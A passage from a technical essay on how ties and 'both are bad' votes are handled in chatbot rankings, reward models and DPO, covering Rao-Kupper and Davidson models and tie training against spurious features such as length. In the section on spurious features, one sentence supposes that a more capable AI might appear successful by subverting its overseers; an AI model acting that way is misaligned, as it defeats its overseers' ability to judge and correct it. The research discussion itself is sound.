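The 2025 Arena 140K release avoids this loss. LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, records each result as a win for model A, a win for model B, "tie" or "both_bad". But anyone who fits a Bradley-Terry model must still turn the four labels into numbers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* page codes a win as 1, a tie as 0.5, and a loss or a "both_bad" vote as 0. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* page lists the same number of comparisons, 128,287, but describes the same three values as win, tie and loss, without mentioning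 "both_bad".

The choice can change the apparent winner. Suppose 100 people compare two models, and 40 prefer A, 24 prefer B, 19 call it a tie and 17 say both are bad.

| How the analyst counts "both are bad" | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win for each | 58 | 42 |
| A loss for each | 49.5 | 33.5 |
| A loss for A, and so a win for B | 49.5 | 50.5 |

Counting a loss for both models keeps A ahead and records the voters' dissatisfaction, but the scores no longer add up to 100, and Bradley-Terry requires that they do. An analyst who sees only A's zeros and assumes that B won those votes would put B ahead. If the models were listed in the opposite order, the analyst would see only B's zeros, and the same assumption would put A far ahead.

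A commenter in the Hugging Face discussion suggested counting "both are bad" as a win for human intelligence over both models. This would distinguish the vote from a tie, but the imaginary human would never lose, so its rating would rise without limit unless other votes counted as losses. Its rating would also rise as voters became harder to please.

The label also affects later votes. On LMArena's 2025 site, a visitor could continue the conversation with two new models after voting. If one answer had won, both new models received it as context. After a tie or a "both_bad" vote, each received the previous answer from its own side. After a "both_bad" vote, the two models could therefore start from different rejected answers, one of which might contain a worse mistake. About 30% of votes came after the first in a session, and LMArena counted them all in its rankings.

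At present, a visitor who thinks the left answer is better but neither is usable can report only one of those opinions. Chen and colleagues suggest asking people to choose the better answer and to say separately whether the answers are acceptable. Forcing a choice in the first question would bring back the arbitrary picks that a tie button avoids, so it seems better to keep "tie" there and move only "both are bad" to the second question.

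## Treating a tie as a third outcome in reward learning

A reward model has to score responses it has never seen, whereas a chatbot ranking needs only one score for each chatbot. The reward model also often learns from a single judgement of each training pair. When that judgement is a tie, the developer can drop the pair, train on it with balanced labels, or replace the Bradley-Terry model with a formula that gives ties their own probability.

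If a tied pair is dropped from the training data, the model's margin for that pair depends only on what it learned from other pairs. The margin may then be large even though a person saw no difference.

Balanced labels do teach something. Training adjusts the scores to reduce a loss, a number that is higher when the model gave a low probability to the annotator's answer. For a pair with a winner, the loss is minus the logarithm of the winner's predicted chance. For a tie, balanced labels average the losses for "A wins" and "B wins". If d is the margin and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) is the Bradley-Terry chance that A wins, the average is

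loss = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d) = −½ log [σ(d) × σ(−d)]

The product in the brackets simplifies:

σ(d) × σ(−d) = 1 / (2 + exp(d) + exp(−d)) = 1 / (exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2))²

The sum exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) is twice the hyperbolic cosine of d/2, so

loss = log(2 cosh(d/2))

The loss from a tie is lowest at a margin of 0, where it is log 2, or about 0.693. It rises equally in both directions, reaching 1.127 at a margin of 2, so a tie always pulls the margin towards zero. This pull is weaker than the pull from a vote for B when the margin favours A. At a margin of 2 in A's favour, the loss has a slope of 0.38 for a tie and 0.88 for a vote for B.

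### A threshold for noticing a difference

In 1967, the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published the best-known model that allows ties. It starts from how a person might see no difference between two options.

Suppose an annotator's impression of the gap between two responses is the true margin d plus a random error. If the error follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, and the annotator picks A whenever the perceived gap is above zero, A wins with probability σ(d). That is the Bradley-Terry model. Rao and Kupper added a threshold α, below which the annotator doesn't notice the gap:

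- if the perceived gap is above α, A wins;
- if it is below −α, B wins;
- if it is anywhere in between, the annotator reports a tie.

The chances follow directly:

P(A wins) = σ(d − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − σ(d − α) − σ(−d − α)

Papers usually write the model with strengths, s = exp(score), and a threshold parameter θ = exp(α). In that form,

P(A wins) = s_A / (s_A + θ s_B)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) s_A s_B / [(s_A + θ s_B)(θ s_A + s_B)]

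When θ is 1, there is no threshold, so ties never happen and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. When θ is 3, two equally good responses produce 25% wins for A, 50% ties and 25% wins for B. With the same θ, if A's reward is 1 higher than B's, A wins about 47.5% of the time, ties 41.5% and loses 10.9%.

Roger Davidson proposed an alternative in 1970. It gives each outcome a weight and divides by the total. The weights for the two wins are the strengths s_A and s_B, and the weight for a tie follows their geometric mean:

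tie weight = 2ν √(s_A s_B)

With ν (nu) set to 1, equal responses again give 25% wins, 50% ties and 25% losses. A margin of 1 gives 38.7% wins, 47.0% ties and 14.3% losses.

Davidson's model and Rao and Kupper's model differ in which votes become ties when people are given a tie button. At a margin of 1, a forced choice under Bradley-Terry would split 73 to 27. When people can tie, each response keeps 53% of its votes under Davidson's model. Under Rao and Kupper's, the better response keeps 65% of its votes and the worse one only 41%, because many votes for the worse response came from people who barely saw a difference.

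So an analyst who sticks with Bradley-Terry will make a different error in each case. These are the margins the analyst would estimate when the true margin is 1:

| How people produce ties | Ties dropped | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper, θ = 3 | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The pooled kidney votes suggest that Rao and Kupper's model is more accurate than Davidson's, at least on this data. The forced votes gave a margin of 1.62. For the group that could flip a coin, the Rao-Kupper model gives a margin of 1.48, while Davidson's gives 2.06, the same as dropping the flips. But pooling hides large differences between the questions, so this one case doesn't settle which model is better in general.

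### How much ignoring ties distorts the scores

Liu, Ge and Zhu asked what happens to a reward model if people really see ties but the form makes them pick a winner. They assumed that a person who would have tied picks at random. The forced votes then look the same as balanced labels, and the learned margin is

learned margin = d + log [ (2θ + (1 + θ²) exp(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ exp(−d)) ]

The added term has the opposite sign to d, so it shrinks the margin. With θ at 3, a true margin of 1 becomes 0.77, as in the table, and a true margin of 2 becomes 1.61. The margin never shrinks by more than log((1 + θ²) / 2θ), which is 0.51 here.

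The better response still gets the higher score, and if every margin shrank by the same proportion, a developer could compensate by making the language model follow the reward more strongly. The shrinking does damage because small margins lose a larger proportion of their size than large ones. With θ at 3, very small margins lose a quarter of their size, while a margin of 5 loses a tenth. Small margins are common. In HH-RLHF, a widely used Anthropic dataset, 83.6% of pairs had an average margin between −0.6 and 2.94 across ten reward models.

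This argument assumes that people pick at random when forced to choose between responses they would call tied. In Rao and Kupper's derivation, a person below the threshold still has a faint impression of which response is better. If that person follows the impression when forced to choose, the forced votes fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly and there is no bias to correct. The kidney votes match this account better than random picking, since about 71% of the votes that would have been coin flips, had that option been available, seem to have gone to the more popular patient.

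Liu, Ge and Zhu first tested the idea in a simulation. They invented a reward function, generated votes from the Rao-Kupper model, assigned random winners to the ties, and trained two identical networks, one with Bradley-Terry and one with the tie model. The Bradley-Terry network's margin errors were larger by an average of 0.021 when θ was 2 and 0.035 when θ was 10. The tie model's advantage was small, even though the simulation matched its assumptions.

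They also proposed a correction for existing datasets without ties. During DPO training, it estimates the bias in the model's current margin and subtracts it before computing the loss. A small model's accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs rose from 53.3% to 60.4% with θ at 5. When a larger model trained this way competed with one trained by ordinary DPO, it won 55.8% of the decided comparisons with one AI judge and 53.7% with another. (The researchers let the judges call ties, then left those out of the win rate.)

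However, the correction seems to have the wrong sign. The bias has the opposite sign to the margin, so subtracting it makes the margin larger, and training can stop sooner. In the example above, the model would settle at a margin of about 0.58 with the correction and 0.77 without it, when the true value is 1. If the code follows the published steps, something other than removing the bias must explain the better accuracy.

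### What a tie does in DPO

In DPO, the language model's own probabilities supply the scores. The score of a response is

β × log (probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model)

The reference model is usually a copy of the language model from before preference training, and β controls how close training keeps the model to that copy. The margin between two responses is zero when the ratio of their probabilities is the same under the trained model as under the reference model.

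In DPO, a tie label trains the model to keep the reference model's odds between two responses, rather than making them equally likely. Suppose the reference model is three times as likely to write response A as response B, and annotators call them equal. The loss for this tie is lowest when the odds stay at three to one.

It also means that ties have no effect at the start of training, because the trained model begins as a copy of the reference and every margin is zero. Ties begin to pull the model back only after other pairs have moved it.

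Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, built two versions of DPO, one using Rao and Kupper's formula with θ at 3 and one using Davidson's with ν at 1. The strength of the pull on a tied pair differs between the methods. At a margin of 2:

| Treatment of a tied pair | Loss at margin 0 | Loss at margin 2 | Pull towards 0 at margin 2 |
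|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | None | None | None |
| Balanced labels | 0.69 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| Rao-Kupper, θ = 3 | 0.69 | 1.40 | 0.67 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.23 |

On a tied pair, balanced labels fall between the two tie models, so treating the tie as a third outcome differs less from using balanced labels than it sounds. Rao-Kupper changes the loss more for pairs with a winner. Their loss becomes −log σ(d − α), so the winner has to lead by more before the loss is small.

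Chen, Yang and colleagues tested the methods on translation and summarization. For Chinese to English, a language model wrote 32 translations of each sentence and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a pair with a clear winner, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs, and a French-English set gave about 800. For summaries of Reddit posts, people had already picked a winner in every pair, so the researchers used a DPO model to find the pair with the smallest margin for each post and treated those pairs, about 14,000, as ties.

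They first added the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, labelling the slightly higher-scoring response as the winner. Performance fell on all three tasks, and the models stayed closer to the reference model in KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. When the researchers instead labelled the same pairs as ties and used either of the new methods, the models performed about as well as those trained by DPO without ties, and still stayed closer to the reference.

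Staying close to the starting model is useful because a model that drifts can lose abilities it already had. In a mathematics experiment described in Jinghong Chen's slides about the work, a tie is a random pair of solutions to a school-level problem that a model solved correctly in all eight attempts. The base model scored 70.9% on the test. Training with these ties beat ordinary DPO, and the slides attribute the gain to the model still solving problems it could solve before training.

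The margins on new Chinese-English pairs show what goes wrong when a developer drops ties. These are the averages at the lowest β, with the standard deviation in brackets:

| Training | Margin on clear pairs | Margin on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, ties dropped | 8.2 (12.0) | 0.7 (13.2) |
| DPO, ties given a winner | 2.4 (3.3) | 0.4 (4.8) |
| Rao-Kupper version | 2.9 (4.3) | 0.0 (1.3) |
| Davidson version | 4.6 (5.8) | 0.0 (2.0) |

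The average margin on tied pairs is close to zero in every row, but the margins vary very widely when ties are dropped from training. A margin of 13 corresponds to near certainty, so the model usually rated one of two nearly identical translations as almost certainly better, and it was about as likely to favour either. Rao and Kupper's rule, which used the margins to sort new pairs into clear ones and ties, recognized 33% of the ties after training without them and 72% after training with the matching method. The share of clear pairs it recognized fell from 87% to 75%.

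Ordinary DPO is a weak baseline for these methods because it had to treat each tied pair as having a winner. Comparing them with DPO trained on balanced labels for the tied pairs would show how much their special formula adds.

DPO's starting point also affects how to interpret another result from Liu, Ge and Zhu. They used two large language models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, to label pairs of responses in HH-RLHF that were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama labelled 847 as ties and Qwen labelled 3,553. They then trained models on mixtures of ties and pairs with a preferred response, using either ordinary DPO or a Rao-Kupper version. The Rao-Kupper version won more often as the share of ties rose, and its lead was clear when every training pair was a tie.

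That last case can't show that the model learned from ties. With only tied pairs and a standard initialization, its margins start at zero and training doesn't push them away from zero, so the model should stay almost the same as the reference model. Ordinary DPO, meanwhile, was trained on the winners that the original annotators had to name. The result more likely shows that leaving a model alone can be better than training it on near-arbitrary winners.

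### Evidence from real votes

*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also added Rao and Kupper's formula to DPO, with a threshold α of 0.5, so that two equal responses would tie about 24% of the time. The main data came from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rates responses on several criteria. A pair counted as a tie if its two overall scores were the same. In one such pair, both responses to a question about the dancer Ninette de Valois say the same thing in a slightly different order and scored 8.5, yet one is labeled the winner in the standard version of the dataset.

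The researchers trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on sets of 20,000 pairs with different shares of ties. These are the average scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning:

| Share of ties | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| 10% | 70.6 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| 20% | 70.8 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| 30% | 65.6 | 67.4 | 70.5 | 71.1 |

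TODO did better than DPO in every row, but its largest lead, 4.8 points, came from data with no ties. TODO differs from DPO in that row only in its threshold, which requires the winner to lead by an extra 0.5. Adding ties raised TODO's best score by 0.2 points on Mistral and 0.1 on Llama 3. On a conversation test, Mistral's score under TODO fell steadily from 6.74 out of 10 with no ties to 6.24 with 30% ties. The size of the training set was fixed, so each tie replaced a pair with a winner, and such pairs are probably more useful for training.

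These results are good evidence that the threshold helps, but only weak evidence that the ties do. Guo and colleagues suggest that the threshold helps with decided pairs because it allows for noise in the labels. This is plausible, since the threshold makes the model keep learning from a pair even after it scores the preferred option slightly higher.

They also trained Mistral on votes from the public chatbot arena, where people had chosen the ties themselves. When ties went from none of the data to 17% of it, TODO's accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 76.8% to 78.5%, while DPO's fell from 77.5% to 76.3%. Both methods scored higher on the conversation test with ties included, with TODO rising from 5.52 to 5.83 and DPO from 5.50 to 5.71.

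This is the most relevant test for anyone who collects ties from people, and the result is in the direction the theory predicts. The gain of 1.7 points is small, about 25 pairs if the test set had 1,500, as the one for UltraFeedback did.

### A tie as the middle of a graded scale

Liu, Pan and colleagues argue against giving ties their own probability in a reward model. They point out that a reward model only has to produce scores for the next stage of training, whereas a football forecaster needs to predict draws. Rao and Kupper's formula adds a setting that someone has to tune, and a five-point scale would need more such settings. Balanced labels need no extra settings and extend to finer scales by counting "slightly better" as part of a win.

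To test this, they took about 80,000 existing preference pairs and had a large reward model with 27 billion parameters estimate the chance that people would prefer each response. They generated labels from those chances in four ways and trained two small reward models, five times each. On RewardBench, a public test with different kinds of pairs from the training data, finer labels gave higher accuracy:

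| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three options, including a tie | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five options | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The exact chance | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding the tie, but the simulated annotators used it differently from people. When the estimated chance for A was 80%, a two-option label was B one time in five, but a three-option label was always A or a tie. Adding a tie option therefore removed every vote for the less popular response. In the kidney survey, people who had the option to flip a coin still gave the less popular patients 74 of the 655 decided votes.

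In a second experiment, the researchers fixed the training set at 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties. Accuracy on pairs like the training data rose by one to two points for Gemma and by at most about one point for Llama. The RewardBench results had no clear pattern. Gemma's score rose by 1.7 points when a quarter of the pairs were ties but fell slightly when half or three quarters were.

Adding ties changed the loss much more than the accuracy. With no ties in training, Gemma picked the right response in 94% of held-out pairs, but its loss was 6.48, far worse than the 0.693 from always predicting 50%. It must have been extremely confident about pairs that were nearly even. With a quarter of the training pairs tied, its loss was 0.60. As in the translation experiment, ties mainly stopped the model from predicting large differences that weren't there.

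When all the pairs were ties, the loss was 0.693 and the models failed, reaching 44% and 49% accuracy on RewardBench. A model can fit such data perfectly by giving every response the same score, as Christiano and colleagues had warned in their work with Atari clips.

### Both good and both bad

A margin of zero doesn't show whether the two responses are good. Raising or lowering both scores by 5 doesn't change the margin, so it doesn't change the loss in any of the methods above. Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol is safe. Both responses in one pair give the same correct limit, and both in another pair give the same dangerous one. An annotator could reasonably click "tie" each time, and the model would learn the same thing from both pairs.

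*When Labelers Stay Silent* (2026) lets labellers declare a tie when they can't reliably tell two responses apart, then sorts the ties into "both good" and "both bad". Training can then move the language model both towards responses that score well and away from the loser of each pair. This sorting is the training counterpart of the "both are bad" button in the chatbot arena. It also resembles two of the kidney researchers' five models of indecision, in which people flip a coin because both options are good or because both are bad.

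A "both good" label is easier to use than a "both bad" label. A developer can train the model to write two good responses more often, but making two bad responses less likely doesn't determine what the model will write instead, which could be worse. The paper's training methods try to limit unreliable updates that shift the model in arbitrary directions, which is a sensible precaution here.

The paper found that labels from small AI models that could declare ties produced better-aligned models than labels from larger AI models or human experts who had to pick a winner. Using ties already implicit in existing datasets also helped, with no relabelling.

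The comparison supports the claim that a tie option can make up for a weaker labeller. The paper draws a broader conclusion than the comparison supports, that respecting the limits of what a labeller can distinguish matters more than having a more capable labeller. A human expert with a tie option might do better still, and would probably use it less often, because an expert can see differences that a small model misses. Even so, a tie option is useful to developers who can't afford experts, because cheaper labellers no longer have to guess.

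### What all these methods take a tie to mean

Very few of the ties in these experiments came from people:

| Work | Where the ties came from |
|---|---|
| Liu, Ge and Zhu | A simulation, and two AI models asked whether responses were equally good |
| Chen, Yang and colleagues | Close scores from an automatic metric or a DPO model, metrics that disagreed, and pairs of correct solutions |
| Guo and colleagues | Equal scores based on GPT-4's ratings, and one set of human votes |
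| Liu, Pan and colleagues | A large reward model's scores |
| *When Labelers Stay Silent* | AI labellers that could decline to choose, and ties implicit in existing datasets |

Researchers built most of these ties to mean that two responses have nearly the same value, so a method that pulls their scores together is right for those pairs. People also click "tie" for other reasons, and in those cases the same method can wrongly teach the model that the responses are nearly equal in value.

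Ambivalence is harder to handle. Suppose one response to a medical question is cautious but vague, and the other is specific but risky. An annotator who feels strongly about both safety and usefulness clicks "tie". The model learns that this much vagueness is exactly as bad as this much risk, and it will apply that tradeoff to other responses. As with the coffee and the improved tea, the model would then rank a slightly clearer version of the risky response above the cautious one, although the annotator may still be torn.

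Rao and Kupper's model can partly represent this. With θ at 3, raising the score of one of two equally scored responses by 0.2 lowers the predicted share of ties only from 50% to 49.6%. But the next stage of training uses the scores, not the predicted ties, so the language model still moves towards the response with the higher score.

The kidney question on which most people flipped the coin shows roughly how large the distance is. The vote was 22 to 5, with 35 flips, when people could flip the coin, and 54 to 6 when they couldn't.

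| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| Balanced labels | 0.56 |
| Rao-Kupper, with the threshold fitted to this question | 0.92 |
| Flips dropped, or Davidson's model fitted the same way | 1.48 |
| Forced votes | 2.20 |

No way of handling the ties recovers the margin found when people had to choose. It isn't obvious that one should, since many of the people who chose a tie may have seen a difference and thought it shouldn't count. The models can't represent that judgment, because they infer the size of the difference from how often people decline to act on it.

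One of Chen, Yang and colleagues' extra experiments comes closer to ambivalence than the rest. For another set of translations, they counted a pair as tied if different automatic metrics ranked it differently. One translation in such a pair may be more fluent and the other more faithful, so the two really differ on both counts. The tie-aware methods did better than ordinary DPO on every metric. In DPO, the tie trained the model to keep its original odds between the two, which is a cautious response to conflicting rankings. A separate reward model would have learned to score the two translations equally, which amounts to a stronger claim.

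Ties from people with no opinion distort the learned reward in a different way. Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers about a drug interaction. Sixty understand the question and prefer the first answer by 54 to 6, a reward margin of 2.20. The other 40 can't follow it and click "tie" because there is no abstain button. Balanced labels reduce the margin to 1.05, and the Rao-Kupper model with θ at 3 reduces it to 1.30. Dropping these 40 ties would have given the correct margin, whereas true ties should be kept.

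The effect would be worst on difficult subjects, where more annotators can't tell which answer is correct. A reward model trained on these ties would learn a smaller difference in value between correct and incorrect answers to difficult questions than to easy ones.

Like balanced labels, a tie model with a single threshold gives a margin of 0 both when raters agree that two options are tied and when they split evenly between them. With the threshold θ at 3, it predicts in both cases that each option will get 25% of the votes and that 50% will be ties. Letting the threshold vary from pair to pair, as Ameli and colleagues did for chatbots, could distinguish the two cases, but only with enough votes to estimate the thresholds.

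*What Does Disagreement Mean?* identifies which answers a developer needs to collect to tell such cases apart. It describes each question by the average direction of preference, the amount of lasting disagreement between people, and the share of people for whom neither option is right. One forced vote per person reveals only the average, and a 50-50 result could come from two firm camps or from everyone guessing. Asking the same people again reveals lasting disagreement, because people with firm views repeat their answer, while those who guess do so only half the time. Letting people abstain reveals the share for whom neither option is right. With both repeat votes and abstentions, a developer can estimate all three quantities.

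### Other signs of a weak preference

Developers can also estimate how strong a preference is without a tie button. Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues note in *ResponseRank* that a forced choice can show that someone prefers apples to oranges and bananas to grapes, but not which preference is stronger. They estimate strength from signals such as how long people take to answer and how often annotators agree. These signals are noisy, because a slow answer may come from a close call or from a long response that took time to read.

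*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) collects labels that record which of two preferences is stronger, and uses them in training to set a larger required margin for some pairs than for others. Comparing two preferences takes less precision than putting a number on each. The paper also reports that getting more of the weak preferences right, at the expense of strong ones, can raise a model's accuracy on held-out pairs while making its written responses worse. Accuracy counts a near-tie and an obvious difference equally, so a developer who judges ways of treating ties by accuracy alone may choose one that produces a worse chatbot.

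## Using ties to teach a model what does not matter

The methods above use a tie to bring the scores of two responses together. A tie can also teach a model the more general lesson that a feature on which the responses differ, such as length, doesn't matter. If a 50-word answer and a 200-word answer are equally good, the extra words added nothing, and a model that scores the longer one higher is wrongly rewarding length.

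Length, agreement with the user and the appearance of success at a task can all be spurious features, meaning that they accompany quality in the training data without making an answer better. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, are especially concerned about apparent success. In training, the best way to look successful is usually to do the job well, but a more capable system might find other ways, such as subverting its overseers.

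Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) prove in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that correct labels and plentiful data do not, in general, solve this problem. They propose adding ties to the training data as a remedy.

### Why correct labels are not enough

Thornley and his co-authors describe the setting in terms that favour the developer:

- The model's score for a response is a weighted sum of its features, and training changes only the weights.
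- No combination of irrelevant features tracks any combination of relevant ones perfectly.
- The labels never name the worse response as the winner.
- The developer can draw unlimited pairs from the same source.

The proof also assumes that training moves the weights only a little, so that margins stay well below 1. Under these assumptions, DPO gives weight to irrelevant features if winners have more of them on average or if gaps in them correlate with gaps in quality, except in special cases where these two effects cancel. The same result applies to a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula.

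A model with two features shows how this happens. Suppose it scores a response as a × correctness + b × length. The margin on a pair is then a times the gap in correctness plus b times the gap in length. For small margins, the usual loss on a pair with a winner is close to

(margin − 2)² / 8 + a constant

so training tries to give every pair a margin of 2. Now suppose the more correct response always wins. It leads by 1 point of correctness in half the pairs and by 3 in the rest. Whatever its lead, it is one unit longer in three quarters of the pairs and one unit shorter in the others. The average loss is lowest when

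5a + b = 4

a + b = 1

which gives a = 0.75 and b = 0.25. Length gets weight because correctness alone leaves the margin too small on the close pairs, and the winner's extra length usually makes up some of the difference. More pairs from the same source wouldn't change the averages behind these equations, so b would stay at 0.25.

The weight on length does no harm while longer answers are still better. If that changes, a response that is one point more correct but four units shorter will lose. Moya and colleagues split the error after such a change into a part that comes from the limited sample and a part that comes from the weights that even unlimited data would produce. A larger sample reduces only the first part.

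One important exception to the theorem occurs when annotators sometimes pick the worse response, with exactly the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry model gives for the true values. The full loss is then lowest when the model reproduces those probabilities, which requires zero weight on length. With unlimited data of this kind, the problem would disappear. In one of the paper's simulations, annotators followed the formula and ignored the irrelevant features. The weights on those features rose early in training and then drifted down, as this exception would predict.

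Real annotators are unlikely to follow the formula so exactly, and a short training run may stop before the weights come back down. The theorem's assumptions also conflict somewhat, because perfect labels push margins towards 2, where the small-margin approximation is rough. The result is a good reason to expect irrelevant weights, but it doesn't guarantee them in every preference dataset.

### Adding ties with balanced labels

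In tie training, the developer collects pairs of responses with equal true value and adds them to the ordinary training pairs with balanced labels, either by picking a winner at random or by including each pair twice with opposite winners. The loss function doesn't change.

Suppose the two-feature model is trained on a tied pair whose lengths differ by three units. The gap in correctness is zero, so correctness adds nothing to the margin whatever its weight. With b at 0.25, length contributes the whole margin of 0.75. As the previous section showed, the loss from balanced labels is lowest at a margin of zero, and only reducing b can bring the margin to zero here.

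Random labels still change b, because their effects don't cancel. A label favoring the longer response raises b by an amount proportional to 0.32, since the model already gave that result a probability of 0.68, while a label favoring the shorter one lowers b by an amount proportional to 0.68. Both labels are equally common, so b falls on average until it reaches zero, where the two effects are equal in size.

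Solving the same equations with ties making up a quarter of the training pairs gives these weights:

| Training pairs | Weight on correctness | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| Strict preferences only | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| With ties whose lengths differ by 1 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| With ties whose lengths differ by 3 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Ties only | Stays at its starting value | 0 |

The weight on correctness rises slightly, towards the 0.80 it would have if length were not an input to the model. Moya and colleagues found the same shift in a simulation with ten features, so the ties were not just shrinking every weight.

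The last row shows why a developer can't train on ties alone. Every tied pair has a correctness gap of zero, so the model can't learn from ties whether correctness is good or bad. It has to learn that from some strict preferences.

In the paper's simplest case, the irrelevant features vary equally in every direction, with variance v among the strict pairs and w among the ties. If a share p of the pairs are strict, the fraction of the irrelevant weight that remains is at most

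p × v / (p × v + (1 − p) × w)

If the ties vary five times as much as the strict pairs, a dataset with 30% ties reduces the weight on the irrelevant feature to at most 32% of its former size.

This guarantee also assumes that adding ties doesn't make the strict pairs push the model harder towards irrelevant features. With several irrelevant features, correcting one could in principle increase the model's reliance on another. In that case, the theorem limits an overall measure of the irrelevant weights, but some individual weights may not fall.

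Ties are also limited in DPO because they only restore the reference model's odds, so if that model was already long-winded, the trained model would be too. A separate reward model has no such starting point, so ties can reduce its weight on length to zero.

### What the experiments found

Moya and colleagues first tested linear models with five relevant and five irrelevant features. The weights on the irrelevant features followed the formula closely, falling to about a third of their former size. But the paper describes simulated annotators whose choices depended partly on those features, so the experiment is better evidence for the remedy than for the claim about correct labels.

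They next trained neural networks on inputs in which a second, fixed network had mixed the relevant and irrelevant features together. The main test reversed the correlation, giving better options worse irrelevant features. With strict preferences alone, accuracy was about 25%, well below guessing, and it stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 pairs to 128,000. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, accuracy reached about 70% with 32,000 pairs. With little data, ties made hardly any visible difference.

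The networks received only noisy measurements of quality, while one irrelevant signal tracked quality with much less noise. Using that signal was the best way to predict the training labels, so it isn't surprising that more of the same data didn't help. Real annotation can have this structure too, since the length of an answer is easier to measure than its accuracy.

The third experiment trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to recommend one of two invented hotels. Each hotel's true value was calculated from its price, distance, star rating and amenities. Seven other details, including street number, lobby size, staff numbers and building age, correlated almost perfectly with that value in the training data but had no effect on it. The researchers trained the model with DPO on 5,000 strict pairs, then tested it with the correlation kept, removed and reversed.

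| Training data | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict preferences only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| 30% informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |
| 30% uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |

In an informative tie, one hotel, chosen at random, got the best values on the irrelevant details and the other got the worst. In an uninformative tie, these details followed the hotels' true values, so two nearly equal hotels had similar details. Both kinds of tie added the same amount of data, so the ten-point difference in the reversed test must come from the contrast in irrelevant details. This contrast made almost no difference in the test with the correlation removed.

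A model that ignored all seven details should score about the same in every column. The model trained on informative ties doesn't, so it still uses the details somehow. It also did better with the correlation reversed than with it removed, which is odd because a model that still favoured better-looking details should do worst when the correlation is reversed.

Even a small number of ties improved accuracy considerably. In a separate series of runs, accuracy in the reversed test rose from 64.1% to about 75.5% when ties made up a tenth of the training set (roughly 560 ties), and to 86.4% when they made up half.

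These results contrast with those of Chen, Yang and colleagues, who found that performance dropped when they added ties to ordinary DPO and always labelled the higher-scoring response as the winner. Moya and colleagues warn that labelling ties in one direction introduces bias, and their balanced labels barely reduced performance on the original hotel task. The tasks differed too much to show that the labelling explains the contrast, but a developer who finds that ordinary DPO handles ties badly has reason to try balanced labels before dropping the ties.

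### Choosing which ties to add

In a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) studied which ties help most. If a model already gives two tied responses the same score, training on the pair changes nothing, so the researchers trained a model on strict preferences, measured the gap between its scores for the two responses in each candidate tie, and kept the ties with the largest gaps.

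They tested this on hotels again, and on real pairs of safe and unsafe responses with emojis added. Safe responses usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test. With 500 ties, accuracy on hotels was 92.1% when the ties were chosen by margin and 74.6% when they were chosen at random. On the emoji task, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

The follow-up also found that some ties increase reliance on irrelevant features. In linear models, a formula correctly predicted the direction of a tie's effect 99.8% of the time, and it was right about every tie it predicted would do harm. Adding more ties should still help on average, but a developer can't assume that each one will.

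### Objections and replies

One reader of the post thought the method was close to cheating, because it prevents a model from learning a correlation by adding data in which the correlation is weaker. Tie training does do that, but the reply was that it's an especially easy way to do it. A developer who wants pairs in which the better answer is shorter must already suspect that length is a problem. The two answers in a tie only need to be equally good, and if they differ in many ways, training on them can reduce the weight the model gives to features that nobody has thought of.

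This would be the method's biggest advantage, but the experiments don't test it. In each one, the researchers knew which features were irrelevant and built ties in which those features varied. A fairer test would have one team collect varied ties and another choose which correlation to reverse.

Another objection is that a developer who can find near-equal pairs could work out which response is slightly better and train on that. Thornley and colleagues reply that the winners of close comparisons will still tend to have more of the irrelevant features, while balanced labels remove that link completely. The extra information about quality also approaches zero as the two responses approach equality. Close comparisons take more work to judge, and length or polish is most likely to sway them. Whether to use slight preferences depends on how good the judges are. An exact checker, such as a program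 that counts errors, could make them worth using.

A developer can also train on pairs chosen so that the better response is shorter. Thornley and his co-authors accept that each such pair reduces the weight on length more than a tie does, but this method works only for features that the developer can name and measure. It also has no natural stopping point, so too many of these pairs would teach the model to dislike length.

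In a related approach, *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) uses pairs that differ only in style, but always labels the style that usually loses as the winner. It gives these pairs enough weight to cancel the average style difference in the other pairs. In the two-feature example, applying this to length would eventually make the model's weight on length negative. The paper doesn't compare its labels with random ones, so it isn't clear which works better in practice.

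The hardest objection is about who decides that two responses are equal. One reader imagined a quick judgement that correlates at 0.8 with true quality and a more careful one that correlates at 0.95. Ties based on the careful judgement could reduce the model's reliance on whatever misleads the quick one. The reply was that this is right, though tie training admittedly can't correct errors that both judgements make.

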